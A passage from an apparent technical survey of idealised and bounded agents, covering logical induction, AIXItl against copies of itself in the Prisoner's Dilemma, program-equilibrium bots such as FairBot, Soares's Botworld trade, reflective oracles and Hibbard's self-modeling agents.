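So in the long run the inductor won't give a statement a probability of 30% while expecting to give it 60% next week. Roughly, if it supposes that its later probability for a statement will be above 95%, it gives the statement a probability of at least 95% now. The exception is self-referring statements whose truth depends on the exact later probability.

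Löb's theorem prevents a formal system from having comparable trust in its own proofs, but an inductor can still learn from experience that the system is reliable. For any computable function *f*, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction within *f*(*n*) symbols approaches 1 as *n* grows. The probability it assigns to arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction of any length stays strictly between 0 and 1.

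### Unknown deadlines and long running times

These theorems describe what happens in the long run, not how soon the prices become useful. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for each provable statement, a day from which its price stays within a chosen margin of $1. With such a function, one could determine whether any given statement has a proof by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price is too low for a provable statement. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no general method can determine whether any given statement has a proof.

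The definition of a logical inductor guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day. A logical inductor still satisfies the definition if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. An agent therefore can't rely on the theorems to predict what one particular program will do tomorrow, because they concern infinite sequences of statements.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an exact running time, since it depends on how one lists the traders and tries out prices, but they call that of logical inductors "abysmal". To test a set of prices for 100 statements directly, the algorithm has to consider 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of true and false. A useful trader may also arrive very late. If the traders are listed in order of length, one of 100 bits may be around number 10^30, so it joins on about day 10^30. The algorithm then multiplies that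 trader's orders by 2^(-*k*), where *k* is the trader's number in the list.

An inductor can learn patterns in programs far slower than itself, but it must be slower than the traders it learns from, for the same reason that Leshem's combined predictor needs more computation than its members. If a program could calculate each day's prices exactly in polynomial time, a trader could run it, bet against the price of "this statement costs less than 50 cents today" and gain at least 50 cents every day.

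Logical induction also doesn't specify which questions are worth thinking about or what to do with the answers. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a related theory for agents that face a series of decisions, such as bets on digits of π. If a digit looks random, these agents learn to value a bet on it at its average payoff.

### What each method delivers, and when

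| | What the agent gets | When it gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the exact output | after the program's full running time, plus the overhead of simulation |
| Proof | certainty about the output or some property of it | when the search finds a proof, which may be at once or never |
| Logical induction | a probability | every day, though it may be worthless until some unknown day |

Suppose an agent has a million steps per cycle, and its best action depends on the output of a program that takes a trillion. Simulating the program would take about a million cycles, so the answer would come too late. A proof search may find the output within the first cycle, as it could for a program that sums odd numbers, or it may fail in every cycle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a proof search with a fixed budget can only succeed or fail, whereas a logical inductor assigns the statement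 a price in the meantime. An inductor fast enough to help this agent could use only very simple traders.

Logical induction still depends on running slow programs. In the π example, the trader that corrects a price of 6 cents profits only when the deductive process establishes the digits, and as far as anyone knows, that means calculating them. The inductor can use the results for early digits to predict later ones, but only after those early digits have been calculated.

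## Meeting a copy or a rival of similar size

In 2003, on a mailing list about general AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he knew of a fair test on which a human would do better than AIXItl. The human would be an upload, a program that simulates a brain, and would fit within the bounds *l* and *t*. The test had to be physically possible, and only the total reward would count.

Shane Legg guessed that the test would be about Gödel's theorem. An examiner could show AIXItl a series of mathematical statements, some unprovable, and reward it for correctly saying which are true. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would do well, because it would learn from its rewards whatever rule the examiner used to mark the answers. He expected it to beat humans by a wide margin.

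His own test was the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. With typical rewards, a player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

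Yudkowsky argued that even a selfish upload would cooperate with its copy, because it can work out that both will make the same choice. He thought AIXItl can't reason like this. Its copy takes far more than *t* steps per cycle, so no candidate can simulate it, and AIXItl has no way to represent "a copy of myself".

Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, replied that he didn't see this kind of weakness in AIXI or believe it had one, but said he hadn't thought very hard about it. Wei Dai pointed out that game theorists don't generally accept the upload's reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter had named superrationality.

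Yudkowsky's test is not a counterexample to Hutter's theorem, even if the theorem is read as saying that AIXItl does at least as well as any policy within its bounds. The theorem actually compares the rewards that policies claim they will get, and covers only policies with a proof that they never claim too much. On either reading, it compares policies in the same environment, and in Hutter's model the environment receives only the agent's actions. In the test, the environment also receives a copy of the player's program, so the upload plays against an upload and AIXItl plays against AIXItl.

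### Would AIXItl defect?

AIXItl is less certain to defect than it seems, because its choice depends on which environment programs have the most weight. Two kinds of program matter here.

A program is "fixed" if the opponent's move doesn't depend on what AIXItl does in the current round. One example is a program that runs a copy of AIXItl on the copy's own history. Under a fixed program, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

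A "mirror" program takes AIXItl's current action and returns it as the opponent's move. It predicts a copy's moves perfectly, because two identical deterministic programs with the same history always act alike. It still misdescribes the physical set-up, since no signal passes between the players. In a mirror environment, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1.

Let *q* be the mirror programs' share of the total weight, and suppose all the rest belongs to fixed programs. In a single round, cooperating is better if

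$$2q > 1 - q, \qquad \text{that is, if } q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With no experience of the game, *q* depends entirely on the choice of universal machine. Whether more rounds help depends on the moves played. If both copies have always defected, "the opponent always defects" fits the record as well as the mirror does, and more rounds of mutual defection can't separate them. If the moves have varied, a program that lists the opponent's moves must grow with every round, while the mirror stays short. The only other programs that fit the record without growing are those that compute the moves from some rule, such as AIXItl's own code. That code might have 10,000 bits, which would make its weight negligible compared with the mirror's.

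AIXItl could therefore end up cooperating with its copy because of a false theory. Yudkowsky conceded that this might happen in simple games, and that AIXItl would never see later evidence of the mistake. He expected AIXItl to do worse than an upload in more complicated cooperation problems, but he hadn't proved it.

### The time bound, the separate environment and the decision rule

If AIXItl defects against its copy, a faster agent would have the same problem. Even if the agent knew the copy's move with certainty, but treated it as a fact about the environment, it would earn more by defecting. It would get 4 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. Agents with reflective oracles can predict opponents as powerful as themselves, and they still both defect in a single round.

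By contrast, AIXItl's limits do cause its trouble with the hash-function game in *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, and that game involves no copy.

A second possible cause is the assumption that agent and environment are separate. Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that two identical agents of this type could never fully understand each other, because none of an agent's hypotheses contains the whole agent. That is true of AIXI and the bounded mixture, but too strong for AIXItl, because the environments that determine its policies' value include some that contain AIXItl.

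A commenter on Bensinger's post suggests putting several AIXItl machines in a room with cameras and mirrors, and letting each read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, one of them might find that the simplest explanation of the data is that the same kind of program runs every machine, itself included. Another commenter objects that a full model of AIXItl doesn't fit within AIXItl's bounds, but a machine wouldn't need one to notice that the others behave as it does. A third commenter distinguishes an ally, which acts in the agent's interest, from another instance of the agent, whose actions correlate with the agent's own output. An agent can learn such a correlation from data.

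Knowing that the other machine runs the same program isn't enough to make AIXItl cooperate. AIXI's formula compares actions by changing *a* while keeping the environment program *q* fixed. If *q* contains a copy of the agent, the copy's move stays the same whichever action is being considered, so defecting scores higher.

Yudkowsky proposed a different decision rule. His "Golden Law" is that identical decision processes give identical outputs wherever they run, and that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of all of them. He credited Dai with a simpler version, in which the agent compares the state of the whole multiverse under each choice. *Towards a New Decision Theory* develops this idea for a program *S* choosing an output *Y* for an input *X*. The immediate consequence of the choice is that every program that calls *S* with input *X* receives *Y*. Against an exact copy,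 either both must cooperate and get 3 each, or both must defect and get 1 each.

Hal Finney objected that game theorists call cooperation irrational even when it leads to a higher payoff. He compared it to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you a closed box and an open box with $1,000 in it. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more, yet the people who take only the closed box leave with $1 million. Yudkowsky answered that if an action reliably earns more, game theory has to change. The argument continues, but a pair of cooperators wins by the challenge's measure of success, which was reward alone.

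The new rule doesn't need much computing time either. Two programs can check whether they are identical by comparing their texts, which takes about as many steps as the text has symbols. So the decision rule is the main problem in this game. The separate environment also contributes, because the formula cannot represent a link between the agent's choice and the copy's. The time bound matters more when the opponent is similar but not identical, because comparing texts then doesn't show what the opponent will choose.

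### When each player simulates the other

Game theorists have also studied games whose players are programs that can read each other's code. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) explains that such a program may use the opponent's code in any way. For example, it could be written to cooperate only if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a", though nobody would have a reason to submit that program.

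A more sensible program runs its opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the resulting move. It cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It never finishes when it plays against itself, because each run starts another.

A time limit stops this regress but doesn't produce a prediction. Suppose the program has a million steps, uses 1,000 of them to read the opponent's code and start the simulation, and gives the rest to the simulation. After about 1,000 levels the steps run out, and the innermost program plays a default move. Every level above copies it, so both players make the default move. If that move is to cooperate, an opponent can waste steps until the simulation returns the default, then defect in the real game.

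Oesterheld found a better way to end the regress. His program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. Each level has a 5% chance of being the last, so two such programs go about 20 levels deep on average, and only about 0.6% of games go deeper than 100. The two programs always end up cooperating. An opponent that always defects earns 4 in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. Running time has no fixed upper limit, however, so a player with a strict deadline still needs a default move for the rare long games.

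### Cooperating only with identical code

A program can check whether its opponent is a copy without simulating it. It can use Kleene's theorem to obtain its own text, compare this with the opponent's, cooperate if they are the same and defect otherwise. Game theorists described this program in the 1980s. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz put it into a general theory of games between programs that read each other's code, and showed that both players submitting it is an equilibrium. Each then earns 3, and a player who switches to any other program faces a defector and earns at most 1.

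An agent can recognize a copy of itself by comparing the two programs bit by bit. For a 10-million-bit program, this takes about 10 million comparisons, whereas simulating the program might take 10^18 steps. If the programs match, the agent also knows that the copy will act as it does if their inputs are also identical.

Later writers call this program CliqueBot, since it cooperates only with its own clique. If two groups of programmers independently have the same idea, they will write slightly different versions, which will always defect against each other. Programmers can add a list of acceptable opponents, but someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

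Daniel Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for AXRP, once took part in a tournament of this kind. Many entrants had their programs search the opponent's code for a string that by itself amounted to a promise to cooperate. This method accepts more programs than requiring identical code does, but people still have to agree on the string beforehand.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. The forum post *AI cooperation in practice* introduces this idea with a puzzle involving only one program. The program searches all proofs up to an enormous length for one that shows it will itself return 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. The puzzle is to work out which it returns.

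The program returns 1. One commenter argued that it returns 0, because to find out whether it returns 1 it must first find out whether it returns 1, and so on until it runs out of steps. This would be right for a program that runs itself, but a proof search never runs the program it is reasoning about.

The reason is Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true") also proves φ. The theorem is an obstacle for Gödel machines, but here it helps. Let φ be "the program returns 1", with no limit on proof length for now. The system can prove from the code that if φ has a proof, the program will find it and return 1. This is □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem the system also proves φ. The program therefore finds a proof of φ and returns 1.

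The proof of Löb's theorem shows where the apparent circle comes to an end. The trick behind quines provides a statement ψ that means "if ψ has a proof, then φ". The system can then reason as follows:

1. If ψ has a proof, then "if ψ has a proof, then φ" has one too, since that is what ψ means.
2. If ψ has a proof, the system can check it, so "ψ has a proof" also has a proof.
3. Putting these together, if ψ has a proof, then φ has a proof.
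4. By assumption, if φ has a proof, then φ is true. So if ψ has a proof, φ is true.
5. The conclusion of step 4 is ψ itself, so the system has just proved ψ. Since ψ has a proof, φ follows.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and several colleagues, Yudkowsky among them, applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Take two FairBots, perhaps written in different languages, and let *A* and *B* be the statements that the first and the second cooperate. By their definitions,

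$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B, \qquad B \leftrightarrow \Box A$$

If "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then *A* and *B* each have one, so both players cooperate. In symbols, □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). Löb's theorem then gives *A* ∧ *B*, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

No program can exploit FairBot, as long as the proof system proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 4 by defecting. The 2014 work therefore describes a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it defects against programs that always cooperate.

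PrudentBot's second proof needs a slightly stronger system than its first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that the system is consistent, which a consistent system can't prove about itself. The second proof therefore uses the first system plus an axiom stating that the first system is consistent.

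As described, these programs can't run on a real computer because they search through proofs of unlimited length. If there were no proof to find, a FairBot would search forever and never defect.

### Proofs of limited length

Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that the result still holds when proof length is limited. Let FairBot(*k*) search all proofs of up to *k* symbols, cooperate if one of them shows that the opponent will cooperate, and defect otherwise. Löb's theorem doesn't carry over automatically, because each step of its proof adds symbols, and the finished proof might be longer than *k*. Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length, and used it to show that two copies of FairBot(*k*) cooperate whenever *k* is large enough.

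The proof fits because it only has to describe the search, not go through it. The only part of that description that grows with *k* is the number *k* itself, which has about log *k* digits. Suppose the proof takes 10,000 symbols plus 100 for every digit of *k*. With *k* = 1,000, the proof is too long, and both players defect. With *k* = 100,000, it takes 10,600 symbols, and both cooperate.

In that second case, each player may have to check all strings of up to 100,000 symbols. Even with only two possible symbols, that is more than 10^30,000 strings, so neither player could simulate even a small part of the other's work. Still, a proof of 10,600 symbols is enough to establish what the other player will do. If both limits are large enough, a FairBot can also cooperate with one that has a larger limit and takes vastly more steps.

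Even a short proof can take a long time to find. A search that tries proofs in order of length would need about 2^10,600 attempts to reach one of 10,600 symbols, which is no better than AIXItl's set-up. The programmers could speed up the search by guiding it, for example by supplying the proof that two FairBots cooperate, but each new kind of opponent might then need a new hint.

AIXItl can't simply adopt one of these strategies, because Hutter's model doesn't give either player access to the other's code. AIXItl could get the opponent's code through its observations, but its candidates would still choose actions by the reward they can prove. Since the opponent finishes reading AIXItl's code before AIXItl moves, the candidates would treat the opponent's move as fixed, and the candidate with the highest claim would again defect.

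### Opponents with different budgets

Being predictable is a serious weakness in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win scores 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Two exact copies of AIXItl with the same history make the same move every time, so they always draw, and neither can prevent it.

An agent with larger bounds can beat a smaller one by simulating it. The smaller agent, with *l* = 20 and *t* = 1 million, takes about 10^12 steps per cycle. If the larger agent allows its candidates somewhat more steps than that per cycle, and one of them contains the smaller agent's code and the results of its set-up, that candidate can compute each of the smaller agent's moves in advance and play the winning reply. Once the larger agent follows this candidate, it earns 2 in every round and the smaller agent earns nothing.

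The smaller agent could protect itself by playing each move with probability 1/3, which earns it 1 per round on average, however much computing power its opponent has. AIXItl doesn't do this because its formula assumes an environment program that stays the same whichever policy the agent uses, and against a fixed program a random choice is never better than the best single action. Randomising helps here only because the opponent is predicting the agent, which the formula doesn't account for.

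In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studies a similar game in which one agent tries to predict the next bit and the other tries to avoid being predicted. He adapts Legg's work on powerful predictors to show that this game is an arms race in computing power for agents with enormous resources. His software experiments suggest that the same is true for agents with more modest resources. The arms race is between deterministic players, since any predictor gets only half the bits right on average against an evader that flips a fair coin.

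In some games, an agent also does worse because it can predict its opponent. One is Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has so little computing power that the agent can run the predictor's whole program and see the result before choosing. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code.

Suppose the agent runs the predictor, learns whether the closed box is full, and then chooses. Whatever it has learned, taking both boxes gets it another $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out without knowing the details of the agent's calculation, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A much slower agent that can't run the predictor gets $1 million if it takes only the closed box, knowing that the predictor will anticipate its policy.

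In a forum discussion of the problem, one participant imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player has a device that can determine what any program does and the opponent does not. The player would naturally start by finding out what the opponent will do. Once it knows, its better reply is to defect, whatever the answer. An opponent that can foresee this will defect too, which leaves the player worse off than if it had not looked.

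Another suggestion in the same discussion is that the stronger player could weaken itself on purpose if it benefits from being predictable. An objector replies that an opponent who has read the player's source code would know it was only pretending to be weaker. The player would have to permanently turn itself into the simpler program, which requires the ability to change its own code.

### The Botworld trade

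Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, built a game around this ability in 2014. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots move about and carry items. Each robot contains a computer whose program is part of the simulated world, so other robots can inspect and change it.

Soares first sketched a small version with two squares. The player's robot starts in the left square, and a second robot, in the right square, holds a valuable item. The player scores if the second robot is in the left square at the end. The second robot will move there only if the player's robot has joined it in the right square, stayed for two turns, and by then contains exactly the smallest program that never does anything. The player wins by moving right and overwriting its own program with that one.

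An agent that runs AIXItl and sends its chosen actions to the robot's motors can't do this. It can move right and then do nothing, which looks the same from outside, but the other robot can see that the computer still holds AIXItl, calculating that it should do nothing. In the full version, the player trades with a cautious opponent that wants to verify from the player's code that it will keep its side of the bargain. A simple program written for the game can win, even though it is shorter and faster than AIXItl. Soares concluded that AIXItl is no longer superior to every other agent within its bounds once it is part of the world it acts in.

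Several commenters thought he was blaming the wrong component. One argued that AIXItl only outputs a string of bits, and somebody has to build the part that turns it into movements. If that part can't make the robot turn right, no program can win a game that requires turning right, however intelligent it is. In the same way, a robot whose output can't reach its own code is badly wired. The commenter added that humans would fail this game too, since nobody can replace their brain's activity with a fixed list of commands.

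Soares replied that one could connect the output to the code, but the resulting machine would stop being AIXItl as soon as it changed itself. The theorems about AIXItl assume that AIXItl keeps choosing the actions. He didn't know what could be proved about an agent that picks its own replacement. He also saw no reason to stop wanting an ability in an ideal agent just because humans lack it.

Another commenter agreed that a rewired AIXItl would quickly turn into something else, but expected the result to be useless. Its first change would be close to a guess, and a bad guess might leave no agent able to learn from the mistake. On this view, the simple program wins because its designer already knew the rules of the game, and being part of the world has little to do with it. Any agent that starts without such knowledge would face the same danger.

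A third proposed a workaround in which the robot saves a backup of AIXItl, runs whatever program AIXItl outputs, and then restores the backup. If these programs come from a language in which every program halts, the robot always returns to AIXItl. Each of AIXItl's actions is then a choice of program for the robot to run, so AIXItl can safely experiment with its own code. This works as long as nothing interferes with the backup. But the opponent in Soares's game is looking for a commitment, and a robot that will restore its old program hasn't made one, so an opponent that can see the backup should refuse to trade.

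The commenters also disagreed about whether AIXI-like agents could learn to modify themselves sensibly. The agents' hypotheses include worlds in which their outputs stop having any effect at some point and a "successor" program takes over their body, which describes self-modification quite well. But an agent needs to give this hypothesis a high probability before its first modification, when it has seen no evidence of what a modification does. A guardian that prevents fatal mistakes, as parents do for small children, might give it the chance to find out. Soares didn't dispute that such an arrangement might work, but he thought it a roundabout way to study self-modification when one could start with a model designed for the purpose.

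## Agents whose hypotheses include themselves

AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself. AIXItl's program can be short enough to meet its own length bound, but it takes too long to run to meet its time bound. One way to give an agent hypotheses that include it is to let every program consult an oracle that answers randomly when a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Another is to let the agent learn a model of itself from its past actions and rewards. Some proposals combine the two.

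### An oracle that sometimes flips a coin

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time, and each has the other's code. If each could predict the other, the first would always match the second's choice and the second would always avoid the first's, which is impossible. A stronger machine doesn't solve this problem, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A device that determines whether ordinary programs halt can predict those programs, but it can't always predict other programs that use the same device.

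They propose a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does program *M* print 1 with a probability greater than *p*?" *M* may flip coins, and it may also consult the oracle. If *M* always finishes and prints 0 or 1, the oracle answers:

- yes, if the probability is greater than *p*
- no, if the probability is smaller than *p*
- yes or no at random, if the probability is exactly *p*

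Suppose a program *D* queries the oracle on whether *D* itself prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so that *D* prints 1 with probability 1 - *x*. If 1 - *x* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always return yes and *D* would never print 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 - *x* were less than 1/2, the oracle would always return no and *D* would always print 1, which is also a contradiction. So *x* must be 1/2, and *D* prints 0 and 1 with equal probability.

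If *D* asks about 70% instead of 50%, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers yes 30% of the time and *D* prints 1 70% of the time. In both cases the oracle is right about the probability, although nobody can predict which bit *D* will print.

A program can estimate another program's probability by querying whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. The queries may not reveal the exact value, because the answers become random when the queried value equals the probability.

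Some programs never finish. Suppose *M* prints 1 with probability 30%, prints 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats *M* as if it printed 1 with some fixed probability between 30% and 50%. This turns every program into a complete hypothesis about the next bit, though it doesn't reveal whether the program halts.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. They don't say how to build one in general. A question to the oracle counts as a single step, no matter how long the program being asked about would run.

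### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can use the oracle to compare two actions without simulating anything. Suppose action A has an expected utility of 0.8 and action B has 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes down a program *E* that would try both actions in a model of the world and print 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(B) - u(A) + 1}{2}$$

where *u* is the utility of the outcome. Here this is 0.4 on average. The agent asks whether *E* prints 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. The oracle says no, so the agent chooses A.

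An agent's model of the world may contain other agents of the same type, whose models may contain the first agent. This doesn't cause an infinite regress, because each agent only asks the oracle a question and never runs the others. UCAI can run forever when two actions have exactly the same value, but here the oracle picks one at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves.

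### A universal predictor on its own list

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) note that the environments in these theories can't contain systems as powerful as the predictor, which they call "a pretty fundamental flaw". They remove it by giving every hypothesis access to a reflective oracle.

A reflective oracle keeps programs that never finish from making the universal mixture harder to compute than its members. Every program assigns a definite probability to the next bit, and any other program can find this probability by querying the oracle. To compute the mixture's prediction to within 1%, a program goes down the list of hypotheses, adding up their weighted probabilities until the remaining weights are too small to matter. This program uses only ordinary computation and the oracle, so it is already on the list.

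That calculation requires computable weights, and some of the usual choices aren't computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) handles the harder cases with a predictor that obtains its own code through Kleene's theorem and queries the oracle about its earlier predictions, without ever running itself. For each hypothesis on the list, the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, so the usual bounds on prediction errors apply.

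With the oracle, the predictor can learn even Putnam's contrary program. At every step, this program queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, then prints the less likely bit. The program is also on the list of hypotheses, so the predictor has to learn it. Whenever the predictor gives one bit even a slightly higher probability, the program prints the other, and the predictor's loss is at least one bit greater than that of the program's own hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a weight of 2^(-100), this can happen only about 100 times on average. From some point on, the predictor must give both bits a probability of exactly one half, which is the correct prediction because the program's output is then as random as a series of coin flips.

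### Learning to play against equals

In a game, realizability requires that a player's hypotheses include the other players' strategies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if this condition holds for all players of a repeated game, and each maximises expected reward, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. But for two decades, theorists knew only small classes of strategies that meet the condition. In one such class for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class.

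Reflective oracles provide a much larger class, which contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to mixtures of strategies in the class. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein first used it in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), for players who don't know the rules of the game or even that other players exist. Wyeth and colleagues later gave the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which each player knows their own rewards.

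A player who maximises expected reward in an unknown game may wrongly believe that trying anything new is too dangerous, and so never find out otherwise. The 2016 result therefore uses Thompson sampling. The player picks a hypothesis at random, favouring likelier ones, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing within a small margin of the best reply approaches 1.

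In Matching Pennies, both players end up choosing heads about half the time, although a player who maximises expected reward has no reason to randomise unless both options are worth exactly the same. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in 2001 to argue that such players can't learn to predict each other, because tiny random changes to the rewards would break every exact tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that the oracle can restore the tie through how it fills in the probabilities of programs that never finish. These probabilities are part of each player's beliefs, so the oracle has enough freedom to make the two values exactly equal.

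All of this requires the players to share one oracle. For example, two drivers on a narrow road must both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, and each has a reflective oracle that leads the drivers to follow it. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could collide even if both reasoned flawlessly. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for players in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. A single agent that predicts only itself and its surroundings doesn't have this difficulty.

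### Limit-computable, with no deadline

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* also proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. An ordinary program can therefore approximate the oracle's answer probabilities to what Wyeth and colleagues call "arbitrary but unknown precision". The program's estimates converge to the right value, but there is generally no way to compute how close they are. After estimates of 0.31, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.50, for example, the next may still be 0.9.

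Reflective AIXI is limit-computable, while AIXI with an unlimited future is not, so adding more powerful hypotheses has made the agent easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any point to get its current guess. That guess may be worthless whenever we stop it.

No algorithm can calculate how long to wait until an estimate is within, say, 10 percentage points of the true value. If one could, a program could wait that long, find out roughly how likely the oracle is to say that the program itself prints 1 more often than not, and do the opposite. The program would use no coin flips, so the oracle would have to predict it with certainty, and the prediction would be wrong. The diagonal argument fails only as long as no program that consults the oracle can work out the oracle's answer probabilities.

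Some reflective oracles aren't even limit-computable. A reflective oracle may use any probability for a program that never prints anything, so its answers about such programs can encode a sequence that no program could approximate.

### Oracles for programs with a time limit

The obvious next step is an oracle that only answers queries about programs that finish within *t* steps. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a loophole in the simplest version. A program with a short time limit can query the oracle about a program with an exponentially longer limit, which can query it about another with a longer limit still. With enough queries, the first program can in effect simulate anything. The post closes the loophole by putting one overall limit on each chain of queries, so that the time available can't keep growing along the chain.

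With limits of this kind, the oracle becomes computable. Fallenstein and colleagues show in *Reflective Oracles* how to calculate the answers to a finite list of questions, provided that the programs concerned ask only questions on the list. Their method turns the list into a game and then looks for a Nash equilibrium. With *n* questions and at most *B* calls to the oracle per program, the game has

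$$n \cdot (2B + 1)$$

players. For each question, one player's chance of choosing "yes" becomes the oracle's chance of saying yes. Most of the others exist to copy these chances, so that a program can consult the oracle several times and get independent answers.

There are about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits. With one question about each and at most ten calls per program, the game has about 44 million players. No known method finds an equilibrium quickly in every game of that size.

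Calculating the oracle's answers also takes more time than the programs that use them have. The argument against a deadline applies here with steps in place of waiting time. If a program could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes about that program, and still finish within *t* steps, it could do the opposite and make the oracle wrong. A time-bounded agent with such an oracle can model equally powerful agents, because they all get their answers from an oracle that is slower than any of them. The oracle removes the contradiction and makes realizability possible, but its answers still take the extra time to calculate. Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computation the main weakness of reflective AIXI, and they don't know how the agent would reason about improving itself.

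### An agent that predicts its own future values

An agent can also learn about itself without an oracle. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) works out how an agent can use a learned self-model to estimate the benefit of a faster computer, an idea from his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

His method is to treat the agent's own success as one more thing to observe. After each step, the agent goes back over its history and calculates how much utility followed each earlier step, with later utility counting less. The value recorded for step *i* at time *t* is

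$$\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u_j}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

rounded to one of a finite set of numbers. Here *u_j* is the utility at step *j*, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the denominator makes short and long stretches comparable. With γ = 1/2 and utilities of 1, 0 and 1 in three steps, the values are about 1.43 for the first step, 0.67 for the second and 2 for the third.

The agent adds these values to its observations and looks for the single program that best explains the whole record. Since the record includes the values, the program has to predict them too. The agent then uses the program to predict which next action will have the highest value, and takes that action without planning any further ahead. If getting more memory has usually led to higher values, the program can include that pattern and predict that the next upgrade will raise them too.

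Hibbard uses the example of chess, where researchers have found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program looks and how well it plays. This relation lets one estimate the strength of a better version before anyone builds it. Because short programs get more weight, the agent also tends to find one explanation for both its own improvements and those of other agents, so it can learn from the other agents' experience.

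Hibbard's agent is computable because every program in its language halts and the agent needs to check only finitely many of them. It scores each program by multiplying 2^(-length) by the probability the program assigns to the record. If a 50-bit program assigns the record a probability of 1/4, its score is 2^(-52), and no program longer than 52 bits can beat it. That still leaves up to about 2^53 programs to run, so Hibbard expects real agents to approximate the search.

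The self-model may be wrong. Its values come from the agent's experience, and an upgrade unlike any before it may not follow the old pattern. The most recent values are especially unreliable, since the 2 in the example comes from a single step.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to universal agents. Its agent, AIQI, has no separate model of the environment. It adds its past returns to the history at regular intervals and uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to forecast the next return. Like AIXI, AIQI takes a weighted average over its hypotheses, whereas Hibbard's agent relies on the single best program.

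### Self-AIXI

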